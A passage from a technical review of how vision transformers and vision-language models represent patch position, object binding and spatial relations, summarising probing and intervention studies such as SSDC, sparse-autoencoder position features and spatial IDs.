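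Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a penalty for unnatural activations when they search for the part of the activations to swap. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this kept the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. They present the penalty as a first step, because altered activations can be closer to natural ones on average and still activate an unused pathway.

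## How models represent a patch's position in the image

Position is easier to study than depth. Researchers know every patch's row and column exactly, and they can remove or alter the positional encoding, which is a vision transformer's only source of this information apart from hints in the image, such as sky at the top.

### Why attention needs a positional signal

The formula for self-attention, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, shows why shuffling the patches only shuffles the outputs. The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a matrix P shuffles the tokens. The queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV, and the table of scores becomes PQKᵀPᵀ, which has the same entries with its rows and columns rearranged. Softmax treats each row separately, so the weights are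 rearranged in the same way. Because PᵀP is the identity matrix, multiplying by PV gives

P softmax(QKᵀ/√d) Pᵀ PV = P softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Without positional encoding, shuffling an image's patches only shuffles the output of self-attention in the same way. The other steps in a layer process each token separately, so this holds for the whole network. A classifier would therefore give a photograph and a shuffled copy of it the same label with the same confidence. Two patches with identical pixels, such as two squares of white wall, would have identical tokens in every layer. The model would keep only the layout inside each patch, because the matrix that turns a patch into a token has separate weights for each pixel.

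### Adding a vector or rotating queries and keys

Absolute encoding has a separate learned vector p for each of the 196 grid positions. Once the model has added it to the patch token x, later layers can keep the position, change it or discard it. If W combines the query and key matrices, the first layer's score for tokens i and j (leaving normalisation aside) is

(xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀW(xⱼ + pⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, which compare content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. Attention can therefore select patches by what they show, where they are, or both. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measured these interactions in DINOv2 and a classifier trained on labels. In both models, the content-content interaction was strongest, followed by content-position.

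Rotary encoding leaves the tokens alone. In the base-size models that Mannes and colleagues studied, each attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer) has queries and keys of 64 numbers. The encoding groups these into 32 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates 16 of the planes by an angle proportional to the patch's row and the other 16 by an angle proportional to its column. If R(a) is a rotation by a, and a plane turns by θ per row, a query q at row r and a key k at row s contribute

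R(rθ)q · R(sθ)k = q · R((s − r)θ)k

The score depends only on the offset s − r. If q and k are both (1, 0) and θ is 30° per row, rows 2 and 5 contribute cos 90° = 0, and so do rows 9 and 12, because both pairs are three rows apart. Different planes rotate by different angles per row, which lets a head distinguish short offsets from long ones. The values aren't rotated, so position affects the tokens only through the attention weights, and it does so in every layer.

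### A correlation and a shuffling control

*Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (Mannes, 2026) introduced the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC), which measures whether tokens are arranged like the image grid. SSDC is the rank correlation between the cosine similarity of two patch tokens and their closeness on the grid, computed over all pairs (19,110 pairs for 196 patches). Closeness is the negative of grid distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the two patches. A score of 1 means that closer patches always have more similar tokens, and 0 means that similarity is unrelated to grid distance.

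The raw score is a poor measure of positional encoding, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. In Mannes's tests, untrained vision transformers without positional encoding scored between 0.57 and 0.64. To control for this similarity, one can shuffle the patches' contents just after they become tokens, leaving each position vector or rotation angle in place. Neighbouring positions then hold unrelated pieces of the picture, so any remaining correlation must come from the encoding.

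Mannes trained small vision transformers on ImageNet-100 and applied this control. The correlation persisted in models that encoded position with learned vectors, fixed vectors made of sine waves, or rotations. It fell to near zero in models trained without a position encoding, as it had to, because shuffling such a model's input only shuffles its tokens. A more informative comparison used models that had position vectors but received freshly shuffled patches at every training step. Their correlation also fell to near zero. The correlation therefore required a stable link between each vector and a place in the image, not just the presence of position vectors.

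The models with a stable link also lost less accuracy on damaged images. Under severe JPEG compression, models with learned or sine-wave vectors lost about 43% of their accuracy, those with rotations lost 30%, and those without an encoding or with shuffled training lost 66%. This suggests that position information helps when content is hard to recognise, although the models may differ in other ways.

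### Added vectors and the features that tile the grid

Mannes and colleagues applied the same measure and control to nine larger pretrained models, of which four use added vectors, four use rotations and one uses both. In a classifier with added vectors, the correlation reached 93% of its peak by the input to the third of twelve layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on the activations entering that layer. For each grid position, they picked the feature most selective for its row and the one most selective for its column.

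Twenty features covered all 196 positions, and in the other three models it took 18 to 24. Nine of the ten row features each responded to one or two adjacent rows, and nine of the ten column features did the same for columns, so the bands tile the grid in order. These bands stayed in place when the image changed. Zeroing the row features cut the R² of a linear probe for the row from 0.99 to 0.51 but left the column readable; zeroing the column features did the reverse.

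A linear probe identified a token's exact position among the 196 possible ones from the autoencoder's reconstruction 99.7% of the time. Zeroing the 20 features reduced its accuracy to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random features left it at 99.1%. But the reconstruction omits about 14% of the variance in the activations. When Mannes and colleagues added this residual error back, the probe's accuracy recovered to between 57% and 93%, depending on the model. The tokens therefore encode position at least twice, like the duplicated fact in Jiang's example, and the copy outside the 20 features is not arranged like the grid.

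The table shows the main edits to the first classifier. Its numbers come from a run with fewer images, so the second row has 16.6% instead of 22.9%. The first two columns of numbers are for shuffled patches, and the last is for ordinary images.

| Edit | SSDC | Exact position read correctly | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 100% | 81.2% |
| Features zeroed | 0.22 | 16.6% | 50.3% |
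| Features zeroed, residual error restored | 0.25 | 67.2% | 61.5% |
| Features taken from the same patch of another image, error restored | 0.76 | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| Features taken from another patch of the same image, error restored | 0.14 | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| Learned position vectors permuted | 0.01 | 100% | 28.5% |

The last row shows that a probe can read a patch's position even when the vectors don't reflect which positions are close together. Permuting the learned vectors still leaves a different vector at each position, so a newly trained probe can identify every position. But neighbouring positions no longer have similar vectors, so the correlation disappears.

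Swapping the position features between patches tests whether the classifier uses them. Across three classifiers, replacing a patch's features with those from the same patch of another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Moving them between patches of one image lowered it by 24 to 31 points more. In one case, a swap changed the label from coffee pot to water jug, although the pixels stayed the same. The swap between images is a weak control because these features respond to position and not to content, so exchanging them barely alters the token. Moving them within an image leaves each token with one position in its features and another in its residual error, and that conflict may cause some of the accuracy loss.

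Zeroing the features avoids the conflict. It lowered accuracy by 14 to 19 points more than zeroing other equally active features did. Replacing the features with their averages had nearly the same effect, so the loss probably isn't due to zero being an unnatural value.

### Rotations and the image border

In the models with rotations, the correlation starts near zero and rises over the first few layers. Removing all rotations left the correlation below 0.02 at the input to the fifth layer. In one model, removing only the row rotations cut a probe's accuracy at predicting a patch's row from 65.5% to 7.8%, close to the 7.1% expected by chance. The probe's accuracy for the column stayed at about 63%.

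Rotations encode only the offsets between patches, so a patch's absolute row and column must come from elsewhere. One possible source is the extra tokens that don't represent patches, such as the classification token. These tokens aren't rotated, so the match between a patch's rotated query and an extra token's key depends on the patch's absolute position. Another possible source is the image border, since a patch in the top row has no neighbours above it.

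At the input to the fifth layer, probes correctly identified a patch's row or column 95% to 100% of the time at the border, compared with 14% to 56% at the centre. Some advantage is inevitable, because an estimate for an edge row can only be wrong in one direction. But if errors were the same size everywhere and equally likely in both directions, the accuracy at the centre would predict only 57% to 78% at the border. When Mannes and colleagues blocked attention from patches to the extra tokens, accuracy at the border was still 72% to 91%, and they conclude that the border is the anchor for position. The extra tokens matter too, especially in DINOv3, where blocking attention to them reduced the correlation from 0.95 to 0.19.

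*What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) shows in a minimal case that relative rotations can yield absolute coordinates. The researchers trained a single attention layer to output each cell's coordinates from a 32-by-32 grid of fixed random inputs. The layer succeeded with rotations but failed without a position encoding.

Because every layer applies the rotations again, later layers can restore position information that earlier layers failed to provide. Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in only the first six layers. By the input to the last layer, the correlation had regained 50% to 71% of the difference between a model with no rotations and the intact model. Models with added vectors did not recover in this way after their position features were zeroed, because their later layers don't add position again.

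The rebuilt structure only partly preserved classification accuracy. One classifier's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 70.5% with the first six layers' rotations off, and to 38.8% with all of them off. A few attention heads did much of the rebuilding, and most of these handled mainly rows or mainly columns. When the early layers' rotations were already off, switching off those of the most important head in the later layers lowered accuracy by a further 4.3 to 7.6 points in three classifiers, a larger drop than for any other head.

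In the model with both encodings, removing the rotations made a patch's exact position slightly easier to read from the tokens entering the fifth layer (88.6% instead of 85.1%), but the model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. The position information in the tokens did not make up for losing the rotations' effect on attention.

Mannes and colleagues found no comparable row and column features in the models with rotations. This is weak evidence that none exist, because in one of these models the autoencoder's reconstruction alone changed the correlation by as much as 0.21. Only one pair of models with different encodings shared a training recipe.

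### The border in convolutional networks

A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, so away from the border it responds to a given patch the same way wherever the patch is. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, still recovered position from trained image classifiers. They froze each network and trained one small convolutional layer to predict a ramp from its feature maps. The ramp's values rose smoothly from left to right and were the same for every image. The correlation between the predicted and true ramps was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the small layer received the image itself.

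They traced the information to zero padding, the frame of zeros that many networks add around each layer's input so that the grid doesn't shrink. Filters at the border respond to the zeros, and each layer carries the effect further inward. Removing the padding from VGG16 cut the correlation to 0.38, though this also disrupted the network, which had been trained with padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues avoided that problem in *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) by training a separate small network for each type of padding. The correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with pixels copied from the opposite side of the image, and 0.20 with no padding.

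They also found that the border affects performance throughout the image. When they placed small pictures on a large white canvas, a network trained with zero padding classified 79.7% correctly, while one trained without padding classified 24.9% correctly. Position information can hurt performance when the answer should not depend on location, as in recognising textures. *Padding-free Convolution based on Preservation of Differential Characteristics of Kernels* (2023) therefore treats the effect of padding as a bias and reviews ways to reduce it. *Improving Translation Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Peripheral Prediction Padding* (2023) replaces the zeros with values that a small model learns to predict.

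### What is left in the last layers

Pawlowsky and colleagues measured how much information about position remains in the output tokens of several vision transformers. They trained linear probes to predict each patch's coordinates in microscope images of materials, which look much the same everywhere and have no natural top or bottom. The R² was 0.97 for DINOv3, 0.76 to 0.86 for two sizes of DINOv2, and 0.07 for a classifier trained on labels. On pure noise, it was at least 0.89 for the DINO models and about zero for the classifier, so image content can't explain the difference.

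This leftover positional information can cause errors. When Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a simple classifier on DINOv2's features and a few hand-labelled regions of battery images, it learned the labels' positions and missed whole classes of material elsewhere. They replaced the positional encoding with a penalty on attention between distant patches, measuring distance as if opposite edges of the image were joined, so that no patch is nearer to an edge than any other. After they retrained the model, probes predicted a patch's position less accurately than a constant guess, but the features still worked about as well for outlining objects in ordinary photographs.

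Models trained without labels may preserve position more strongly, but the figures from Mannes and colleagues make this less clear. With shuffled patches, a probe at the input to the last layer found a patch's exact position 8% of the time in one classifier trained on labels and 91% in another, compared with 69% in the original DINO, which was trained without labels.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced how DINOv2's representation of position changes from layer to layer. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position and examined the classifier's weight vector for each position. In early layers, these vectors spread over many dimensions and the classifier was almost perfect. Its accuracy stayed high until about layer 8, then fell sharply. By the final layers, the vectors lay close to a two-dimensional sheet. Fel and colleagues compare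 this to a change from a code like that of rat place cells to one with two axes, for horizontal and vertical position.

A two-dimensional sheet is enough to record a patch's row and column. But neighbouring positions lie close together on the sheet, so small variations due to image content could make them hard to tell apart. This would explain why exact position becomes hard to read while Pawlowsky and colleagues can still recover approximate coordinates from the output.

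*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* isolates position by averaging the tokens at each place in the image over 5,000 photographs and subtracting the overall average. In DINOv2, these averages kept the grid's two-dimensional arrangement through the middle layers. In a classifier trained on labels, they had collapsed towards a line by the middle layers, which brings some distant patches close together. The averages also include whatever photographs usually show at each place, so they don't measure the encoding of position alone.

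### Neighbourhoods without position

Fel and colleagues then removed the positional directions from DINOv2's final tokens. They reduced one image's tokens to the three dimensions along which the tokens varied most and displayed these as colours. The colours still changed smoothly across the image, with transitions at the outlines of objects. Position had matched the third to fifth strongest dimensions on average, and had never accounted for the largest variations.

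They attribute the remaining smoothness to image content, since neighbouring patches often show the same object and so have similar tokens. The untrained models above likewise scored about 0.6 without any encoding. If this is right, the remaining structure reflects similarity between tokens that happens to follow the image layout.

The evidence is mostly visual, and removing directions eliminates only the positional information that a linear classifier can detect. Other positional information could remain, for example if border tokens varied more than central ones but had the same average. A better test would be to shuffle the patches before running the model and then remove the positional directions. If the smoothness comes from content, it should disappear from the grid.

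### Which claims the evidence meets

The best-supported finding is that a patch's position can be read from the model's activations. Linear probes recover it from the early layers of every tested transformer that has a positional encoding, though in some classifiers they recover little of it from the final layers.

DINOv2's two-dimensional sheet suggests that the model preserves the grid's topology, but a high SSDC does not test this. Only 364 of the 19,110 pairs of patches, fewer than 2%, are direct neighbours, so the score could stay high even if a model confused many of them. A direct test would link the most similar position codes and compare the resulting graph with the grid.

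The rank correlation, which reaches 0.95 in DINOv3's early layers, supports a rough match in the order of distances. It can't show that the model preserves the distances themselves, because it compares only their order.

Classifiers also use position, since accuracy falls when researchers scramble the position features or remove the rotations, but no experiment here shows that they use the map-like arrangement. Permuting the position vectors destroys that arrangement, but it also gives every patch the wrong position, and either change could cause the errors. Training a model from the start with fixed, unrelated position vectors would separate these effects, provided researchers also checked whether a map formed in its later layers.

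## How models represent relations between objects

The arrangement of objects in an image depends on what each patch shows and where the patch is, but a model may represent both without combining them. For example, it can represent implicitly that a cup is left of a plate by having tokens with cup features in patches further left than those with plate features. Recovering the relation then requires comparing the positions of several tokens. The relation is explicit if a simple readout, such as a weighted sum, can recover it from a single vector.

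### What averaging removes

Suppose an image has only two patches, and each token is the sum of a content vector and a position vector. If a cup is on the left and a plate is on the right, the tokens are cup + left and plate + right. Swapping the objects gives plate + left and cup + right. Both pairs have the same average, so averaging the tokens loses which object is on which side. The average can preserve this only if the tokens also contain a component that depends jointly on content and position, such as a vector for a cup on the left that can't be split into a vector for cups plus a vector for the left.

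In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues looked for both forms in six small vision-language models. These models pass an image through a vision encoder, convert the resulting patch tokens with a small network called a projector, and feed them to a language model together with a question. The images came from a driving simulator, and those in each set differed in one respect, such as whether a truck ahead had its left or right blinker on.

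One set of linear probes was trained on the average of all patch tokens, and another on two averages joined end to end, one for the left region of the image and one for the right. Scores were rescaled so that 0% means guessing and 100% means no errors. With the truck 5 metres away, probes on the overall average scored close to zero throughout the vision encoders. The region-wise probes reached about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL, equivalent to raw accuracies of about 93% and 87%, and scored lower in the other models. So in at least two encoders, the grid of tokens preserved a relation that was lost in the overall average.

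The language models then made the relation explicit. Probes on their middle layers took as input the average image token and the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Probe accuracy on the blinkers at short distances rose from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two layers.

Probes could partly decode which side of the road a pedestrian was walking on even earlier, in Ovis2.5's vision encoder, where they reached about 76% accuracy using the average of all tokens. This average could not reveal the side if every token were just the sum of a content part and a position part, so some tokens must combine content and position non-additively.

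### Which patches belong together

A cup usually covers several patches, so relating it to a plate requires some grouping of patches into objects, which cognitive scientists call object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. For patch tokens x and y, the probability of "same object" is

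σ(xᵀWy + b)

where W is a learned matrix, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. The term xᵀWy multiplies entries of x by entries of y and adds up the weighted products, so it can measure whether the two tokens match in particular respects.

A probe that takes a weighted sum of two tokens can't reliably determine whether their image patches belong to the same object. It gives each token a score s, adds the two scores and a constant b, and accepts the pair if the total is positive. To accept both a pair of cup patches and a pair of plate patches, 2s(cup) + b and 2s(plate) + b must both be positive. Their average, s(cup) + s(plate) + b, is then positive too, so the probe also accepts a cup patch paired with a plate patch. Li and colleagues found that probes that multiply features of the two tokens did much better than probes that add them. Self-attention also compares tokens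 through products, so a later layer could in principle use the same information.

The study used photographs in which people had outlined every object. In most pairs of patches, the two patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

| Model | Trained on | Best accuracy | Gain over 72.6% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small | Images without labels | 86.7% | 14.1 |
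| DINOv2 base | Images without labels | 87.5% | 14.9 |
| DINOv2 large | Images without labels | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2 giant | Images without labels | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| Supervised classifier | Labelled images | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 3.7 |

The best probe removes 64% of the baseline's errors, and the masked autoencoder's probe removes about 14%. All of these models are vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce a strong signal.

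The signal also changes with depth. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, such as the red paint on a car and the boat. In the middle layers, it increasingly picked out individual cars. In later layers, it grouped all the red cars together, so a model can separate two instances in one layer and merge them again before its output.

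To test whether DINOv2 depends on this binding information, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each token that the probe reads among the patches of an image. The model's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Newly trained readouts also became worse at outlining individual objects, with their score falling from 35.1% to 28.2%. This suggests that the signal is useful, but the shuffled part may also contain other features. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

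### How far binding reaches

High accuracy could come mostly from neighbouring patches, because pairs from one object tend to lie near each other. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answer depends on distance. For two patches of the same object that are d patches apart, a good fit to the average probability of "same object" is

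P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here c is the value the probability approaches at long distances, a is the height of the decaying part above c, and λ is the number of patches over which that part falls to about 37% of its previous value.

On photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the probability for DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5 patches, so less than 7% of the decaying part remains at 15 patches, and the floor was about 0.43. CLIP gave a similar curve, with a λ of about 7.6 and a floor of 0.42. The masked autoencoder's probe performed near chance, so there was no binding signal to decay.

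The probe does worse on large objects, mainly because they contain more pairs of distant patches. On the photographs that Li and colleagues had used, it recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects covering two to four patches but only 61.6% in objects covering 64 or more. When Singal compared pairs at equal distances, object size made little difference.

Singal describes some decay as "close to expected", because nearby patches tend to have similar tokens whether or not a model binds objects. The study instead emphasizes the floor and its link to object class. Probes confused two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two objects of different classes. A simple threshold on the similarity of the two tokens gave a gap of only about 5 or 6 points.

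The floor is weak evidence that distant parts stay bound. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so an average probability of 0.43 means the probe leans slightly towards "different". The floor would be stronger evidence of binding if the probability were much lower for different objects at the same distance. The class effect also suggests that part of the floor comes from recognising both patches as "car", which doesn't show that they belong to the same car.

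Gaps between an object's visible parts seem to affect binding less than distance does. Partly hidden objects appeared to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, but the difference disappeared when Singal compared objects of equal size. In one example from Li and colleagues, their probe joins separate visible pieces of the same deer.

### Left and right in a single vector

CLIP and similar models compress a whole image into one vector and a caption into another. They score the match by the inner product of the two vectors, which makes searching millions of images fast. But a search for a dog to the left of a sofa also returns images with the dog on the right.

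Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, examined where ten such encoders lose the relation. They began with What's Up, a set of photographs in which, for example, the same object sits to the left of a chair in one picture and to the right of it in another. From the vector z(I) of each image, they subtracted the vector of its mirror image and halved the result:

z⁻(I) = ½(z(I) − z(mirrored I))

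Subtracting the vector of an image's mirror image from the vector of the image itself cancels everything the two have in common. A linear probe on the difference, z⁻, identified left or right with 77% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. Captions could not retrieve the same information. When a photograph competed with its own mirror image, the word "left" or "right" in the caption favored the correct image at chance rates in all ten encoders (47% to 51%).

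The probe could succeed even if the vectors encoded only where the smaller object is, so its success does not show that they connect each object to its place or relate the two objects to each other. The chair or table always stands between 48% and 52% of the way across the picture and shifts by less than 1% of the picture's width between the two photographs, while the smaller object changes sides. The smaller object's side of the frame gives the right answer for 101 of the 102 pairs that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou could check, and the remaining pair is mislabelled.

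To remove this shortcut, they tested real encoders on images of two cut-out objects pasted onto a plain background. They rotated the arrangement in steps of 90° around a fixed centre, keeping the objects upright. As in the cup-and-plate example, the two images in the left-right pair have objects in the same two places and differ only in which object is in which place.

A probe on the single vector distinguished objects side by side from objects one above the other at least 99.8% of the time, but it identified which object was on the left only 46% to 59% of the time. With four possible arrangements, accuracy was 47% to 51%, about the same as knowing the axis and guessing the order. The order was therefore also missing when one object was above the other.

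Nonlinear probes did no better in nine of the ten encoders and reached 61% in the tenth. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou added an artificial nonlinear signal of similar strength to the vectors, the same probes almost always found it. Photographic backgrounds didn't restore the order either.

The patch tokens still had what was needed. Give each patch j a horizontal coordinate xⱼ from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and let pⱼ be its token, converted so that it is comparable with text. For a text vector t, such as the one for "cup", compute

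m(t) = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼ(pⱼ · t)

where N is the number of patches. Patches on the right that match the word raise m, and patches on the left that match it lower m. If m(plate) is greater than m(cup), the readout places the cup on the left. A vertical coordinate does the same for above and below. With nothing to train, this method identified the correct one of four arrangements 81% to 99% of the time.

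The formula supplies the coordinates and makes the comparison, so its success shows only that the encoder's tokens indicate where each object is. Those positions represent the relation implicitly, but the encoder may not have computed it.

The method also works on ordinary photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched 118,287 COCO images and compared each correct image with others that contained the same kinds of objects in the opposite arrangement. Ordinary scoring ranked the correct image higher 51% to 53% of the time for left and right, and 50% to 53% for above and below. Adding the spatial readout raised these figures to 81–96% for left and right, and 78–93% for above and below.

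Probes on the single vector separated "on" from "under" perfectly in What's Up. These two are easier to separate than a purely geometric relation, because the photographs also differ in whether one object supports the other. In cluttered photographs from another data set, probes on the single vector could not separate left from right, so their success in What's Up may be limited to simple scenes.

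### Locations attached to words

Vision-language models that pass the whole grid to a language model do not have to compress the image first. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where such models connect an object's location with its name. They asked the same left-or-right question about an image and its mirror image, then copied some activations from one run into the other.

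Copying the image tokens from a mirrored image reversed the model's answer in early layers but had no effect in later ones. Copying the text tokens reversed the answer from the middle layers onwards, and copying only the words for the two objects, such as "dog" and "cat", reversed it in a narrow band of middle layers. Copying from an image that differed in colour instead had no consistent effect. These results suggest that information about location passes from the image tokens to the words for the objects.

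Kang and colleagues then isolated this information, which they call a spatial ID:

1. Place a picture of an object in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid, against varied natural backgrounds.
2. Ask whether the object is present, and record the activation vector of the word for it at one layer.
3. Subtract that word's average vector over all 16 cells, which removes what the activations have in common, such as the object's identity.
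4. For each cell, average the remaining vectors over many objects.

The result is one vector per location. These vectors form an approximate grid when plotted along their main horizontal and vertical directions. The plot is weak evidence by itself because the researchers calculated the two directions from the same 16 vectors, which makes an orderly arrangement more likely.

Interventions using COCO photographs give stronger evidence. Kang and colleagues added the vector for one location to the activation of the word for an object and subtracted the vector for the mirrored location. Adding vectors for places further right made the answer "right" more likely, and adding vectors for places further left made it less likely. Similar changes shifted answers about whether objects were near each other or whether one was between two others.

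Across 11 models, adding the vectors most likely to reverse an answer did so in a median of about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%, a rate high enough to show that the edits were large enough to disrupt the models. Random vectors are also a lenient control, for the same reason as the random directions in the depth experiment. An equally long vector for another property, such as colour, would be a stricter control.

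Kang and colleagues suggest that spatial IDs come from the positional encodings of image patches. When the word "cup" attends to the patch that shows the cup, it picks up the patch's content and positional component. Averaging over objects removes the content and leaves a linear transformation of the positional encoding. In one analysis, a linear fit from positional encodings explained at least about 85% of the variation in the spatial IDs.

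This makes each object's location explicit, but a relation involves two locations. A vector for "cup, left of centre" doesn't determine whether the cup is left of the plate, so later layers still have to compare the cup's location with the plate's.

### Two sources of order

Some questions do not name the object they ask about, as in "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?", so the model has no word to attach the target's location to. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies such questions with rows and columns of three objects.

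Researchers trained linear probes on the projector's output tokens for each object to predict whether the object was first, second or third. The probes gave the same answer for background patches in a strip running across the image in line with that object. The objects were in fixed places in most of these images, so the probes may have relied only on the patches' positions.

The next experiment tested whether the language model uses this information. In an image with a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, Cui and colleagues replaced the tokens of the left-hand strip with tokens from another image in which the red square was on the right, and did the reverse on the other side. The red square's tokens were still on the left of the grid, but they now came from a patch on the right. The answer changed from red to blue, so the model relied on the position encoded in the tokens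 rather than their order in the input. Replacing only the squares' tokens, without the background around them, did not reliably change the answer.

Cui and colleagues then removed the vision encoder's position information. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. In the middle layers of the language model, swapping only the squares' tokens now changed the answer. The language model had evidently encoded the order itself, presumably from the tokens' places in the input sequence. Cui and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the main source of order information and the language model a secondary one.

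This result is compatible with spatial IDs. Kang and colleagues asked about two named objects, and the tokens for those names can hold the objects' locations. Cui and colleagues instead asked the models to identify an unnamed object from its location. A model could use the vision encoder's position information in both cases but transfer it to different tokens.

Cui and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers about COCO photographs by adding the probes' directions to all the image tokens.

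| Model | Original accuracy | With the probes' directions | Failures corrected | Corrected with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 53% | 72% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 82% | 54% | 13% |

The difference between the last two columns shows that the probes' directions have a special effect on spatial answers, but it is less clear that they strengthen the representation of the objects' order. As written, the formula adds the same vectors to every token, which leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. Directions from a horizontal probe also corrected almost as many vertical failures as those from a vertical probe (33% against 35%). Cui and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a shared code for order, but a more general shift towards spatial information could produce the same result. The table's figures also come from choosing the strength of the addition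 separately for each question, although gains remained when Cui and colleagues chose it using other images.

### Whether models lack spatial relations

A model may represent a relation and still answer a question about it incorrectly. The error can occur because the encoder doesn't represent the relation, because pooling removes it, or because a later stage receives it but doesn't use it. The experiments include examples of each.

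It is hardest to prove that information is absent from the encoder. When the truck in the driving images was 20 metres away or more, even region-wise probes failed to identify which blinker was on, probably because a distant blinker covers very few pixels. If so, the encoder has lost a small detail rather than the ability to represent left and right. A finer division of the image or a nonlinear probe might still recover the information.

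The explanation that pooling loses information has clearer support, because a readout worked on the patch tokens of the rotated pairs but not on the pooled vector. However, this explains failures only in systems that compress an image to one vector, not in a language model that receives the full grid of patch tokens.

Both kinds of system sometimes fail to use available information. In the driving study, one model, InternVL3.5, answered the blinker question at close to chance with the truck 5 metres away, while a linear probe on the last-token vector of its final layer was almost perfect. The model computes its output word from that vector in a single linear step, so the information was in a usable form but did not favour the correct word. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, where a linear probe can't find the information either. The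 comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it was trained on hundreds of labelled examples of this exact task.

At short distances, region-wise probes on some models' vision encoders could decode which way a bicycle or pedestrian was facing. The language models mostly failed to make this information explicit, although they had done so for the blinkers. A good implicit representation of a relation therefore doesn't guarantee that later layers can extract it.

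Kang and colleagues traced errors in two other models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2. When a model answered wrongly, its activations for the object words tended to encode the wrong locations, so the later layers were often using those locations correctly. The researchers blurred parts of the images and found signs that LLaVA had failed to detect the objects properly. Llama's errors seemed to arise when information passed from the image to the words. They describe both diagnoses as preliminary.

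These differences affect what training can fix. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch and varied how many captions stated a true spatial relation. Even when every caption did, the models scored at chance on left and right, and their text vectors for the two words remained almost identical, with a cosine of 0.987. Kang and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on synthetic images with an added penalty for wrong spatial IDs. The model reached 91% on questions about COCO photographs, compared with 85% after the same number of steps without the penalty.

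## How models represent the layout of a three-dimensional scene

A picture shows whether a cup appears to the left of a plate, but not whether the two touch. In the simplest model of a camera, a point X metres to the right of the line of sight, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead appears in the image at

(fX/Z, fY/Z)

where f is a constant of the camera. A point 1 metre to the right and 2 metres ahead therefore appears in the same place as a point 5 metres to the right and 10 metres ahead, if both are level with the camera. Objects at these two points overlap in the picture but stand about 9 metres apart in the room.

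Dividing by Z also changes apparent sizes. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) gives the example of a cube that has to pass between a cylinder and a sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, but the cube is closer to the camera. On the ground, the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85, so the cube fits. When shown the picture, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube doesn't fit, but they answered correctly when shown a map of the scene from above.

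A scene's layout can be viewer-centred or world-centred. A viewer-centred layout gives positions relative to the camera, and a world-centred layout gives them relative to something fixed, such as a corner of the room. If the camera is at c and R describes its rotation, the two are related by

p(viewer) = Rᵀ(p(world) − c)

When the camera turns 90° to the right, a lamp that was 2 metres ahead of it is 2 metres to its left, but the lamp's world-centred position stays the same. Distances between objects are the same in camera-centred and world-centred layouts, so a test based only on those distances can't show which layout a model represents.

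### Depth from height in the picture

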